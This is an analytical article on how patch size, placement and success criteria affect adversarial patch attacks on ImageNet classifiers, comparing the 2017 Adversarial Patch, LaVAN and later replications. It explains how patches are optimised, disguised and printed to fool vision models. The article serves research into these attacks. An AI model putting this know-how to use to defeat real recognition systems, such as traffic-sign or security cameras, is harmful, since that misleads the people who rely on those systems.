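# How the size and placement of an adversarial patch affect its success against image classifiers

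## What is an adversarial patch, and how are its size and success measured?

An adversarial patch is a contiguous block of pixels, usually a square or a disc, that makes an image classifier give a wrong answer when it replaces part of a picture. It changes one small region visibly and by any amount, whereas most earlier adversarial examples changed the whole picture by amounts too small for people to see. An attacker can paste the patch into an image file, or print it and place it in front of a camera. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) described the first universal, printable patch, and *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) described a smaller one that leaves the main object uncovered.

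How often an adversarial patch works may depend on how much of the image it covers, where it is placed and what else is in the scene. Published success rates are hard to compare because experimenters count different events as a success and choose positions by different rules. The same patch on the same classifier can have a success rate near 0% under one convention and near 100% under another.

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs one number, the class score, for each class on its list. Most of the experiments use neural networks that learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as "banana" and "electric guitar". The class with the highest score is the prediction. A function named softmax turns the scores z into confidences that add up to 100%:

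p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes and scores of 5, 3 and 1, the confidences are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If something in the picture raises the second score from 3 to 6, the classifier picks the second class with 72.7% confidence, even though the first score is still 5. A patch can therefore succeed by raising another class's score above that of the correct class, without removing any evidence for the correct class.

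### The formula and the computation

Pasting a patch into an image has a simple formula:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

Here x is the original image, δ holds the patch content, and m is a mask of the same dimensions as the image, with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the patch completely replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Karmon and colleagues use this formula (their running text mistakenly puts a minus sign before the last term, but their equation and algorithm do not), and so do Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) in *ImageNet-Patch*, a set of ten ready-made patches for testing classifiers. The number of ones in m is the patch's size, and their location is its placement.

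To find a good δ, the attacker starts with zeros or random noise, pastes it into the picture, and runs the classifier. The attacker then computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each patch pixel to most improve the attacker's objective. The attacker moves all the patch pixels a little in that direction, clips any values outside the valid colour range, pastes the new version in, and repeats, often thousands of times. The mask keeps the gradient at zero outside the patch, so the rest of the picture never changes.

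The objective varies between papers. Brown and colleagues maximise the logarithm of the target class's confidence. Karmon and colleagues maximise the target class's score minus the score of the class the network originally predicted, which pushes the prediction towards the target and away from the original class.

A patch that comes out of this procedure for one picture and one position has no particular reason to work anywhere else. The remedy came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who wanted whole objects that a network would misclassify from any angle. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, draws fresh random transformations at every gradient step, so that the steps improve the average result over all of them. Brown and colleagues applied the idea to patches and added random images and random positions:

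δ̂ = arg max_δ E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(δ, x, l, t)) ]

The operation A rotates and scales the patch according to t and pastes it into image x at location l. ŷ is the target class, and E is the average over random draws of x, l and t. Each step estimates that average from a small sample rather than computing it exactly. Pintor and colleagues, for instance, ran 5,000 rounds using 20 photographs from different classes, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre.

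The result is a universal patch, a single pattern for many images. For an image-specific patch, the attacker computes a new pattern for each image and may also choose its position for that image. A universal patch is harder to make effective because the attacker cannot tailor it to the peculiarities of one image.

### What the attacker wants and has access to

In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, write the two goals side by side. If f_r(x') is the score of class r on the patched image, y the correct class and t the target, then

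untargeted: arg max_r f_r(x') ≠ y

targeted: arg max_r f_r(x') = t

As long as t is not the correct class, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not vice versa. An untargeted attacker can therefore use a looser objective and reduce the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score until it falls below zero.

The attacker's access to the model also matters. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including the gradients that the procedure above needs. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but can often submit inputs and read the outputs. Some of these attacks use confidence scores and others only the final label. Croce and colleagues use scores. Their program tries a random change to the patch or its position and keeps the change if the scores move toward the attacker's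 goal.

The other black-box route is transfer, in which the attacker computes the patch on models they can access and hopes that it also works on a target model they can't. Brown and colleagues use "black-box" in this sense. They computed a patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth. Papers also use the term for patches tuned through thousands of queries to the attacked model, although the two kinds of patch are quite different.

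### Coverage

Coverage is the patch's area as a percentage of the image's area. For a square patch of side s in a square image of side S, it is 100·(s/S)². The sizes that recur in the literature have the following coverages.

| Patch (pixels) | Image (pixels) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 42×42 | 299×299 | 1.97% |
| 50×50 | 224×224 | 4.98% |
| 25×25 | 224×224 | 1.25% |
| 16×16 | 224×224 | 0.51% |
| 10×10 | 224×224 | 0.20% |
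| 8×8 | 32×32 | 6.25% |

A square patch's coverage depends on the square of its side length, so halving the side from 50 to 25 pixels cuts the coverage to a quarter. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) says that a 10×10 patch covers "barely 2%" of a 224×224 image, but the correct figure is about 0.2%. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (Fendley, Lennon and colleagues, 2020) describes patch size as a percentage of the image's edge length. A patch that spans 30% of the edge covers only 9% of the area.

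How much of an image a patch covers depends on the image's size as well as the patch's pixel count. The 8×8 patch has fewer pixels than the 10×10 patch but covers about thirty times as much of its image, because that image is only 32×32, the format of small-picture collections such as CIFAR-10. Input size also differs among ImageNet models, so a 50×50 patch covers 4.98% of a 224×224 input but 2.80% of a 299×299 one. Shape matters too, since a disc fills only 78.5% of the square around it. The 16×16 patch is the same size as the squares used by many vision transformers, classifiers that divide an image into a grid of squares and relate these to each other. A 224×224 image has 196 such squares. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, lined up their patches with that grid.

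### What counts as a success

Three criteria for success are common. The loosest counts any error. A stricter one requires the target class to rank first, and the strictest also requires it to reach a confidence of at least 90%. An image that meets a stricter criterion also meets the looser ones, provided that the target is not the correct class. Pintor and colleagues add a more lenient version of the targeted test, in which the target need only be among the five or ten highest-scoring classes.

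Papers use similar names for different measures of success. Pintor and colleagues use "success rate" only for how often the classifier predicts the target class. Kimhi and colleagues took patches from that same collection, each computed for a particular target, but counted any error as "attack success". Gu and colleagues call the rate of errors a "fooling rate". *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by reporting attack success and target-class success in separate columns for each patch size, model and placement rule.

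Studies also differ in which images they count. Suppose a classifier gets 70 of 100 images right without the patch and 42 right with it, all of them among the original 70. Untargeted success is 28 out of 70, or 40%. The robust error, which counts every wrong answer on the patched images, including images the model already got wrong without the patch, is 58%. Accuracy falls by 28 percentage points. Croce and colleagues report the success rate on correctly classified images in some experiments and the robust error in others, and state which they are using. Untargeted success below always means the error rate among images that the model classified correctly without the patch.

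Success can also be counted across positions. In an invented example, an experimenter tries one targeted patch at the same ten positions in each of four images, all classified correctly before the patch is added. The cells give the number of positions, out of ten, that meet each criterion.

| Image | Any error | Target ranked first | Target at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 1 |
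| C | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 |

There are at least three ways to summarize these forty trials as a percentage. The first is to average success over all positions, which is what random placement estimates. The second is to calculate the share of positions that work in each image (90%, 50%, 40% and 20% if any error counts as success) and then count the images where that share exceeds a threshold, such as one half. The third is to count the images where the patch works at its best position.

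| Statistic | Any error | Target ranked first | Target at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over random positions | 50% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Images where more than half the positions work | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Images where the best position works | 100% | 75% | 50% |

The patch, the classifier and the pictures are the same throughout, and the success rate runs from 0% to 100%.

Kimhi and colleagues compute all three kinds of figure from a dense grid of positions. Their ASR_q is the share of images on which the patch causes an error at more than a fraction q of the positions. At q = 0 it is the best-position figure, since one working position is enough. Its average over all values of q from 0 to 1 is the random-placement average, which therefore equals the average share of working positions. The share adds information only through how it varies between images. In the example, the 50%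 average does not show the difference between image A, where the patch works almost anywhere, and image D, where it nearly always fails.

A fixed placement rule uses the same position for every image, such as the bottom right corner. Its success rate depends on whether the images' weak spots coincide, and in the invented case it could be anywhere from 0% to 100% for any error. A guided rule chooses a position based on the image, for example by looking for the main object, without trying every position. The rule used to compute a patch can also differ from the one used to test it, and Fendley and colleagues varied the two separately.

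The best-position figure needs the most care, because it can only rise as the experimenter tries more positions. If each position had an independent 10% chance of working, one try would succeed on 10% of images and the best of ten on 65%. Neighbouring positions are not independent, so the real gain is smaller. The figure describes an attacker who can test many positions on the image under attack. Someone who sticks a printed patch on a wall and cannot control where the camera points will have a success rate closer to the average over random positions. For that situation, some experimenters average over viewpoints as well. *Patch Attack Invariance* (Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina, 2021) defines a score that averages targeted success over a range of camera angles or distances, and then over several target classes.

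### Why a harmless patch belongs in the experiment

Any opaque square can cause errors by hiding part of the image. Fendley and colleagues explain that position might matter because a patch on an important region replaces cues for the correct class with cues for the target class, whereas a grey square only hides cues. The two effects are harder to separate for larger patches because, as Lennon and colleagues note, these are also more likely to cover the object that the correct label describes. Without a comparison such as a grey square, a curve of success against coverage doesn't separate the effect of hiding cues from that of adding them.

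To separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of covering pixels, researchers can test a harmless control patch of the same size, at the same position, in the same images. Suppose that in the invented case a grey square causes errors at 8 of the 40 image-and-position pairs, or 20%. Then roughly 30 of the adversarial patch's 50 percentage points come from its pattern, and the rest come from covering pixels, which any patch would do.

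The right control depends on the success criterion. A grey square will almost never make a classifier output "toaster", so it is a weak control for a targeted attack. Brown and colleagues compared their toaster patch with a photograph of a real toaster, which tests whether the computed pattern works better than showing the target object. Pintor and colleagues compared their patches with randomly generated ones. Gu and colleagues filled squares of the image with natural corruptions such as noise and blur, which leave some of the original content recognisable and so hide less than a solid block would.

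A control must also go through the same position search as the patch. If the grey square's 8 errors are spread across three of the four images, its best-position rate is 75%, only 25 points below the adversarial patch's 100%.

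## How much of the image did the 2017 adversarial patch have to cover?

In a white-box attack, the 2017 patch had to cover about 10% of the image to make a classifier output the attacker's chosen class about 90% of the time. A patch disguised as a harmless pattern needed about 35%. Both figures are readings of graphs. Brown and colleagues plotted success against size but gave no values in their text, and Karmon and colleagues stated the two figures a few months later in the introduction to their paper. In a 2018 blog summary of the work, Adrian Colyer called the white-box patches "very successful" at 10% of the image size.

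### The size experiment

Brown and colleagues tried to make five networks trained on ImageNet classify photographs as "toaster": Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at a random position in each of 400 random test photographs and measured how often the attack produced that label. With 400 trials, a measured rate of 90% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

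"Adversarial Patch" compared three kinds of computed patch with a control, a photograph of a real toaster rescaled and pasted in the same way. The single-model attack used a patch computed and tested on the same network. The ensemble attack used one patch computed on all five networks together, with its success averaged over the five. The black-box attack used a patch computed on four of the networks and tested on the fifth.

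White-box patches succeed most often, black-box patches less often, and the toaster photograph far less often than any of the computed patches. If a white-box patch covering 10% of the image already succeeds about 90% of the time, larger patches can add only about ten percentage points, so the success rate must rise steeply at small sizes and then level off.

Photographs also did worse than computed patches for objects other than toasters. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019), in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, repeated the comparison on VGG-19 and Inception v3 with ten randomly chosen target classes. They computed each patch on 999 training images and pasted it at random positions into about a thousand test images. Photographs of the target object did worse even though this time any error counted as a success, including errors the photograph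 caused only by covering something in the image.

### Do replications agree with the 10% figure?

The figure is worth checking partly because Brown and colleagues give the patch's scale "as a fraction of the size of the image", which could mean width or area. *craft_attack_patch.py*, a script for attacking skin-image classifiers, appears to derive from their code, as it still has comments about toasters and ImageNet. It measures scale as a share of the image's width and cuts the patch into a disc. A disc whose diameter is 10% of the width covers only 0.8% of the area, whereas one that covers 10% of the area spans 36% of the width. The script contains no success rates to compare with the graph, so it doesn't settle whether the graph uses width or area.

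Published replications suggest that the patch's area matters. In *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020) ran Brown and colleagues' attack on three undefended networks as a baseline for a defence. They used 50,000 ImageNet test images and patches designed to work at any position. The table gives the share of images that each network assigned to the target class and the share that it still classified correctly.

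| Network | Target class, 10% coverage | Still correct, 10% | Target class, 25% coverage | Still correct, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 91.0% | 4.1% | 99.0% | 0.6% |
| Inception v3 | 88.0% | 6.8% | 97.9% | 1.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 88.4% | 9.3% | 94.9% | 2.3% |

The results at 10% coverage almost exactly match what Karmon and colleagues read off the 2017 graph. They also confirm the flattening, since making the patch two and a half times larger in area adds only 7 to 10 points. Without a patch, the three networks classified 69% to 79% of the images correctly. With the 10% patch, nearly all the wrong answers were the target class, and the networks assigned only 2% to 5% of the images to another wrong class. If the patch had worked mainly by hiding the object, the errors would have been spread across many classes.

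*Tutorial 10*, a University of Amsterdam course notebook that re-implements the attack on ResNet-34, uses smaller patches. It computes a separate square patch for each size and places it at a random position, without scaling or rotating it. The coverage figures assume the usual 224×224 input.

| Target class | 32×32 pixels (2.0%) | 48×48 pixels (4.6%) | 64×64 pixels (8.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 48.9% | 90.5% | 98.6% |
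| Goldfish | 69.5% | 93.5% | 98.3% |
| School bus | 78.8% | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| Lipstick | 43.4% | 86.1% | 96.4% |
| Pineapple | 79.7% | 94.5% | 98.7% |

These rates are somewhat too high for a single patch because of an error in the evaluation code. The code tests each image four times but adds each patch to the stored image without restoring the original, so the second test contains two patches and the fourth contains up to four. The error matters little for the largest patches. Even if every test with extra copies succeeded, a single toaster patch must have worked on at least 4 × 98.6 − 300 = 94% of the images, and a single lipstick patch on at least 86%. The 32×32 figures could be much too high, and I would treat them as upper limits.

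The success rate also depends on the target class and the network. Toaster and lipstick were the hardest of the five targets at the two smaller sizes, so the 2017 figure probably comes from a fairly hard class. The notebook's 64×64 pineapple patch had a printed success rate of 98.7% on ResNet-34 but only 65.3% on DenseNet-121, which was not used to compute the patch. Brown and colleagues computed their black-box patch on four networks, which favours patterns that several networks respond to.

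### Why the patch needed so much area

Far smaller changes can fool a classifier when the task is easier. Brown and colleagues cite an attack by Su and colleagues that caused errors on most images by changing one pixel in each 32×32 image, about 0.1% of its area. Su and colleagues could choose a different pixel and colour for each image, and any wrong label counted as a success. The toaster patch had to make the classifier answer "toaster" on images its makers had not seen, at positions they did not choose.

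Each of these demands plausibly increases the area a patch needs. The toaster score has to exceed every other class's score in each photograph, so a patch that is strong enough for an ambiguous picture may fail on one that the network classifies with confidence. Because placement is random, the pattern has to work without particular neighbouring pixels. Scaling and rotation blur or shift fine detail, so the attacker has to use coarser shapes, which take up more room. A targeted patch also has to produce one specific class, even when another wrong class would be easier to reach.

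Brown and colleagues did not relax these requirements one at a time, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the 10% each one accounts for. The Amsterdam notebook leaves out scaling and rotation, and its toaster patch does slightly better with slightly less area, but it also attacks a different network. Karmon and colleagues reduced the area to 2% of the image, but they used a different objective and different rules for placement and success.

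Brown and colleagues argue that the patch works because it is more salient to the network than any real object. In their account, a training photograph may contain several objects but has only one label, so the network learns to pick out the most salient one. Karmon and colleagues doubted this explanation because the gradients in their patched images often pointed to regions outside the patch, but the size curves are consistent with either view.

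### The area cost of disguise

An undisguised toaster patch looks a little like a toaster, which could give the attack away. Brown and colleagues therefore made versions that resembled a tie-dye pattern, by penalising every departure from that pattern and laying a peace-sign mask over the patch during the computation. The penalty moves the pixels away from the values that best raise the toaster score, but a larger patch can make up for this. By Karmon and colleagues' reading, the disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image instead of 10% to get similar success. For a disc, that means a diameter of 67% of the image's width instead of 36%, which is conspicuous in any pattern.

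Later attackers tried to make the patch blend into the picture. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) starts from a realistic image and limits how much each pixel may change. With a limit of 16 brightness levels out of 255 and a relative patch size of 0.3 (30% coverage if that means area, 9% if it means edge length), the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on four networks. Tighter limits lowered the success rate at the same patch size.

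Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, made patches that people could barely see. Their standard patch is 84×84 pixels and covers 14% of a 224×224 image. They choose its position separately for each picture, favouring regions that the network relies on and where people are unlikely to notice a change, such as busy textures. They start from the picture's own pixels and adjust their brightness step by step while keeping each pixel's base colour, making larger changes where the eye is less sensitive.

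In one test, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared patched pictures with the originals. They identified the patched picture 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for pictures altered by a rival method that changes each pixel by at most 16 levels.

Dutta and Zhang also varied the patch size. They tested Swin Transformer Base, a vision transformer, on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, with "toaster" as the target. The similarity score compares the patched region with the original pixels, and a score of 1 means they are identical.

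| Coverage | Targeted success | Similarity within the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.64 |
| 4% | 90.7% | 0.78 |
| 6% | 94.2% | 0.85 |
| 8% | 97.3% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 0.92 |
| 14% | 99.4% | 0.97 |

Success passes 90% at 4% coverage. Covering more of the image mostly makes the patch harder to see, because the attacker can spread the necessary change over more pixels and alter each of them less. At 14% coverage, hiding the patch barely reduces success. When Dutta and Zhang replaced their colour-preserving steps with a standard optimiser, success rose only from 99.4% to 100%, while similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.13. More computing time can partly make up for a smaller patch. At 6% coverage, raising the limit from 1,000 to 3,500 steps increased success from 94.2% to 98.6% and slightly reduced similarity.

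The 35% and 14% figures are not directly comparable, because the tie-dye patch was universal and had to work at random positions, whereas Dutta and Zhang compute a new patch for each picture and choose where it goes. A universal patch is also harder to disguise, since a patch that blends into one photograph would stand out in most others.

### The printed sticker and the phone app

Brown and colleagues also printed the ensemble patch, computed on all five networks, on an ordinary colour printer and put it in real scenes. In their example, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was placed beside the banana, VGG16 classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They advised readers trying it to keep the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. They reported no success rate over a set of photographs, so the demonstration shows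 that a printed patch can work but not how often it does.

Brown and colleagues had computed the patch on several networks, including VGG16. For a harder test, they pointed Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app for phones, at the printed patch. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture, more than in the banana photograph. They gave no percentage. They suggested that the patch did worse than in their digital black-box test because they had not optimised its colours for printing. The app test involved both an unfamiliar model and losses from printing and photographing, so it can't separate their effects.

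Later physical tests also suggest that the digital size curves may not apply to printed patches. Dutta and Zhang printed patches based on a visible sticker design and photographed them with objects of five classes, taking five pictures per object. Untargeted success, which counts any wrong answer, averaged 70%. In *REAP*, Hingun (2023) tested patches on more than 14,000 images of traffic signs with realistic geometry and lighting, and found that success in simpler digital simulations did not predict success under these conditions.

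## How did localized visible noise succeed with 2% of the image?

Karmon and colleagues needed only a fifth of the area of the 2017 patch because each of their patches had to fool just one known network, always at the same size and orientation. Most of their published success rates also come from patches with pixel values that no ordinary picture can contain. With valid pixel values and new photographs, the network ranked the target class first in 74.1% of attempts.

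### The procedure

The attack targeted Inception v3, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the picture and combines their responses layer by layer. The patch was a 42×42-pixel square that covered 1.97% of the 299×299 input.

The program computes the patch step by step as described earlier, with the gap between two class scores as its objective:

maximise z_target(x') − z_source(x')

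Here "source" is the class the network predicted for the clean picture. For a single picture, the program stops when the target's confidence reaches 90%, or after 10,000 steps.

The published pseudocode can't exactly match the program that produced the results. It subtracts the step where the objective requires adding it. It also appears to lower the score of whichever class currently ranks first. If that class could be the target, the objective would subtract the target's score from itself once the target ranked first, and the target's confidence would never climb to 90%. The real program presumably lowered the score of the source class or of the strongest class other than the target.

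For the objective of Brown and colleagues, the logarithm of the target's confidence, the gradient is

∇ log p_target = ∇z_target − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k

At the start, the source class usually has almost all the confidence, so the sum is close to ∇z_source and the two objectives change the patch in nearly the same direction. Later, as the target's confidence approaches 100%, the gradient of the logarithm fades, but the gradient of the score difference does not. Karmon and colleagues found that using scores speeds up the computation, but the formulas are so similar that the choice of objective probably doesn't explain a fivefold cut in area.

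The range of pixel values probably matters more. A network receives each colour value in an ordinary image as a number between 0 and 1. In what Karmon and colleagues call the network domain, the patch may take any value. In the image domain, the program clips the patch to the valid range after every step. The first layer of the network multiplies pixel values by fixed weights and adds them up, so a pixel with a value of 10 can contribute ten times as much as the brightest valid pixel. No printer or screen can reproduce such values, so only an attacker who can feed numbers straight into the network can use a network-domain patch.

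### One picture and one position

The first experiment used out-of-range values and a separate patch for each of about 100 random combinations of picture, target class and position near a corner. The network gave the target class at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases and ranked it first in 91%. In 98% of cases, it no longer predicted the source class. This last measure differs slightly from untargeted success as defined earlier, because the source class is the network's original prediction, which may have been wrong.

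The paper gives conflicting counts for this experiment. It describes 100 combinations in the set-up, refers to "79% of the 110 configurations" in the results, and reports 75 successes out of 100 at the same 90% confidence in the next paragraph. The percentages could mean 87, 100 and 108 successes out of 110, but they fit a total of 100 equally well. With so few trials, the standard error is about four percentage points, so the difference between 75% and 79% hardly matters.

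Karmon and colleagues gave no success rates for image-specific patches whose pixels stay in the valid range. Naseer, Khan and Porikli reported them in *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018). They ran the attack on Inception v3 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using random positions along the border and at most 1,000 steps per image. The target was a random wrong class.

| Patch (pixels) | Coverage | Accuracy | Untargeted success, at least |
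|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.61% | |
| 42×42 | 2.0% | 11.00% | 85.5% |
| 52×52 | 3.0% | 2.79% | 96.3% |
| 60×60 | 4.0% | 0.78% | 99.0% |

The success rates in the last column are calculated from the accuracies. At 2% coverage, the network classified 11.00% of all the pictures correctly, down from 75.61% without the patch. The true success rate is higher if that 11.00% includes pictures the network got wrong without the patch. An image-specific patch with valid pixels can therefore cause errors on most pictures while covering 2% of the image, in a tenth of the steps that Karmon and colleagues allowed.

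### Universal patches

To make a patch that works on many pictures, Karmon and colleagues picked a random photograph from a set of 100 and a random position at every step. They stopped when the target class had reached 90% confidence 30 times in a row. They made patches for 14 target classes in both pixel regimes and pasted each into the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs, for 1,400 attempts per regime.

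| Pixel values | Target at 90% or more | Target ranked first | Source class lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Valid values only | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

The comparison between patches with out-of-range pixels and patches restricted to valid pixels is the only one in the paper that changes a single condition. The restriction lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points under the middle criterion and 21 under the loosest. With valid pixels, 94% of the errors were the target class, so these patches rarely caused any error other than the intended one. The out-of-range percentages also appear in an earlier draft of the paper that describes 20 targets instead of 14, which suggests that nobody recalculated them for the final version.

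Karmon and colleagues then moved the out-of-range patches across the test photographs, trying every second pixel in each direction, or about 16,600 positions per photograph if the patch must fit inside the frame. On average, the target class reached 90% confidence at 83% of the positions, and the network stopped predicting the source class at 97% of them.

The same patches reached 90% confidence in only 43% of attempts in the bottom right corner, so that corner must be an unusually weak position for them. But by the looser criterion, which only requires that the classifier no longer predict the source class, they succeeded in 100% of attempts in the corner and 97% across all positions. The paper doesn't explain this.

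The paper also doesn't report how position affects patches with valid pixel values. In its example, a volcano patch with out-of-range values reduces the classifier's confidence in "gondola" to nearly zero at almost every position in a photograph of a gondola. The volcano patch with valid pixel values was the least effective of the fourteen.

### Shifting a patch by one pixel

The image-specific patches worked only in the exact position where the program had computed them. When Karmon and colleagues moved one by a single pixel, the network returned to the source class with high confidence. The patch also failed in another photograph unless they copied a border of about 25% on each side from the original picture along with it, so the pattern evidently worked together with its neighbouring pixels. If 25% means a quarter of the patch's width, the transplanted square was 63 pixels wide and covered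 4.4% of the new picture.

LaVAN did not report how often its patches failed when moved, but Gu and colleagues later measured the effect of a shift on two other convolutional networks. In its original position, a 16×16 patch made for a specific image caused errors on 30.6% of pictures with ResNet-50 and 39.4% with ResNet-18. After a shift of one pixel, those rates fell to below 0.1% and about 0.2%.

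Larger patches also lose most of their effect when moved slightly. Gu and colleagues shifted 112×112 patches, which cover a quarter of the picture, by four pixels. These caused errors on about 6% of pictures with ResNet-50 and 9% to 11% with ResNet-18. Some of those errors probably come from covering so much of the picture. Even a barely visible patch of that size fooled ResNet-50 98.3% of the time when left in place.

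Such small shifts can affect the patch even though the network slides the same filters across the whole image, because the network also shrinks the image as it processes it, often by keeping only every second position. A one-pixel shift therefore changes which patch pixels each later filter combines, so a patch computed for one alignment need not work at another.

Naseer and colleagues also found that the attack lost its effect after a small shift, and their defence tests suggest that it depends on fine detail. A median filter three pixels wide, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, raised accuracy on pictures with 2% patches from 11.0% to 63.9%. Accuracy on clean pictures with the same filter was 70.6%. The attacker computed the patches without accounting for the filter and might have done better by including it. Light JPEG compression raised accuracy only to 18.1%.

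This fragility doesn't matter to an attacker who edits the image file and knows exactly how the network will receive it. But it rules out using a printed image-specific patch of this kind, because nobody can hold a sticker in front of a camera with single-pixel accuracy.

### Was the main object really uncovered?

Karmon and colleagues state in their abstract that none of the patch pixels covered the main object. Their evidence is that they placed the patches in corners, where they were most likely to miss the object. They report no check against object outlines or bounding boxes, or by eye. ImageNet photographs usually show the object near the centre, but Gu and colleagues collected a set with the main object in a corner, and an object in close-up can fill the whole frame. The claim is probably true of most of the corner patches but not all of them.

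The position sweep can't support the claim, because it covers the whole picture, including the object. How much it implies about off-object positions depends on the object's size. If the object fills a centred square 150 pixels wide, the patch touches it at about 55% of the possible positions. If the patch works at 83% of all positions, then at least 28% of all positions must be ones where it works without touching the object, which is more than 60% of the positions that miss the object. If the square is 200 pixels wide, the patch touches it at 87% of positions, so every success could come from a position where the patch touches the object.

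There was no control patch either, but a patch this small is unlikely to have succeeded just by covering pixels. When Gu and colleagues applied strong natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, to four random 16×16 squares, about 2% of the picture in total, ResNets made hardly any more errors. Hiding part of a whale also wouldn't normally make a network classify the image as a baseball. Karmon and colleagues did not measure whether the patch works better on or off the object. Kimhi and colleagues and others later examined this with dense grids of positions.

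### Some classes are much harder than others

Success varied greatly with the classes involved, even though the patch size stayed the same. Karmon and colleagues tabulated results for their valid-pixel universal patches across 40 source classes and 14 target classes. The table's caption labels the entries average target scores, meaning confidence in the target class, but the text calls them success rates. The selection below includes averages calculated from the full table.

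| Source class | Baseball patch | Tree frog patch | Monitor patch | Volcano patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Banana | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Brown bear | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hatchet | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Academic gown | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of 40 classes | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

A patch covering 2% of the picture can get almost any image classified as a baseball, but a patch of the same size usually fails when the target class is volcano. Karmon and colleagues suggest that classes with local structure are easier to imitate in a small square than classes with global structure. The stitching of a baseball fits into 42×42 pixels, but a volcano is recognisable mainly by its overall shape. They offer this as a conjecture because they tested only 14 of the 1,000 classes.

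Each target's average comes from a single patch, so another run with different random draws might have produced a better volcano patch. The volcano average is particularly suspect because the stopping rule required 90% confidence 30 times in a row, which a patch with an average score of 0.11 would almost never reach. Either the patch worked far better on its training photographs or the program stopped for some other reason.

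The results for source classes are even less certain. If the table uses the same 100 test photographs, each row depends on two or three of them on average. Academic gowns and hatchets may be harder classes to attack, or the test set may have contained one or two unusually resistant photographs of them.

Some independent evidence suggests that the patches imitate their targets. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 22 LaVAN pictures to 200 people online. For each picture, participants saw two labels, the machine's actual answer and one taken at random from the other pictures, and guessed which the machine had chosen. They were also given five example photographs of each class. Eighty-seven percent of participants did better than chance, and the group as a whole beat chance on all 22 pictures. Choosing between two labels is much easier than naming the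 target unaided, but people could not have beaten chance if the patches had looked like pure static.

Gu and colleagues found that whether a patch contains a recognisable object depends on how the attacker computes it. They could recognise objects in patches made for many pictures and positions, but not in patches made for one picture and one position. Universal patches have to contain features that the network associates with the target in any picture and position.

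### Did the network focus on the patch?

Brown and colleagues had explained their patch as an object more salient to the network than any real one. To test this, Karmon and colleagues used gradients to change the misclassified pictures, patch included, until the network predicted the source class again or stopped predicting the target. They then found the 42×42 window with the largest changes. If the patch was the most salient part of the picture, that window should usually have been on top of it.

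The repair's most active window rarely overlapped the patch. For out-of-range patches, it did so in at most 0.5% of cases. For valid patches, ranking windows by their largest single change gave an overlap rate of 0.6% to 0.7%, while ranking them by the sum of all changes gave 5.2% to 5.4%. A randomly placed window would overlap a corner patch about 2.7% of the time, so by the second measure the overlap with valid patches was more frequent than chance would predict.

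This test finds the places where small changes most easily restore the original answer, which may not be where the error comes from. A patch with extreme values may saturate parts of the network, so that small changes to the patch have no effect even though removing it would restore the correct answer. The result also depends on the type of network. When Gu and colleagues measured gradients towards the correct class on ResNet-50, the strongest gradient was inside a 16×16 patch in 0.17% of cases, less than the 0.51% of the picture that the patch covers. On DeiT-small, a vision transformer of similar size, the figure was 8.3%.

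### Why 2% and 10% do not conflict

The 2% and 10% figures come from patches that had to do different things. In the table, an attempt succeeds when the target class ranks first. The 2017 rate is an approximate reading from Brown and colleagues' graph.

| Patch | Coverage | Pictures | Position in the test | Rotation and scaling | Pixel values | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN, image-specific | 2% | The one it was made for | The one it was made for | No | Any | 91% |
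| LaVAN, universal | 2% | New | Bottom right corner | No | Any | 89% |
| LaVAN, universal | 2% | New | Bottom right corner | No | Valid | 74.1% |
| 2017 patch, white-box | 10% | New | Random | Yes | Valid | About 90% |

The test in the first row drops almost every requirement. The test in the third row is the closest to the 2017 experiment because it uses new photographs and valid pixels, and the program also computed those patches for random positions. But it leaves out rotation and scaling, and its result comes from one network and one corner.

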